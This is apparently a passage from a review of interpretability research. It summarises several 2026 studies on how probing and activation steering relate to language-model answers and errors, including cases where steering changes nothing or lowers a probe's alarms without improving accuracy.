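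*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows why such a check matters. Its plan included a preliminary test of whether steering towards a different answer could change the answer at all. Steering changed none of 400 answers, so the paper calls the main steering result uninterpretable rather than evidence that the probed signal has no effect.

Steering also can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of wrong answer. In the first, the model's most probable answer is wrong but at least one of five sampled answers is right, while in the second, none of the five is right. An intervention is more likely to correct the first kind, because the model can already produce the right answer.

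Sometimes an intervention makes a detector raise fewer alarms without fixing the error. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used problems in which an earlier value had been corrupted, and probes could detect the corruption from the hidden state. Removing the corrupted value reduced the probe's alarm rate from 96–100% to 32–39%, but accuracy did not rise in proportion. Judging success by the probe alone would have greatly overstated the improvement.

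Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used a probe to steer models and corrected some of their errors about which items in a prompt belong together. The benefit grew during training in Pythia models of two sizes. In this task the prompt contains the information needed for the right answer, whereas a trivia question requires the model to recall it.

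Activations can also control a model's output without being readable by a probe. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested vectors that make a model perform a simple task, such as naming an object's colour. On most models the vector for this task worked in 48% to 90% of cases, although no probe could find real information about the task in the hidden state. In one Llama model, a probe on the task scored 0.824, below the 0.882 of a control probe trained on labels unrelated to the input. A search that starts with the most readable neurons could therefore miss the activations that control an answer or its confidence.
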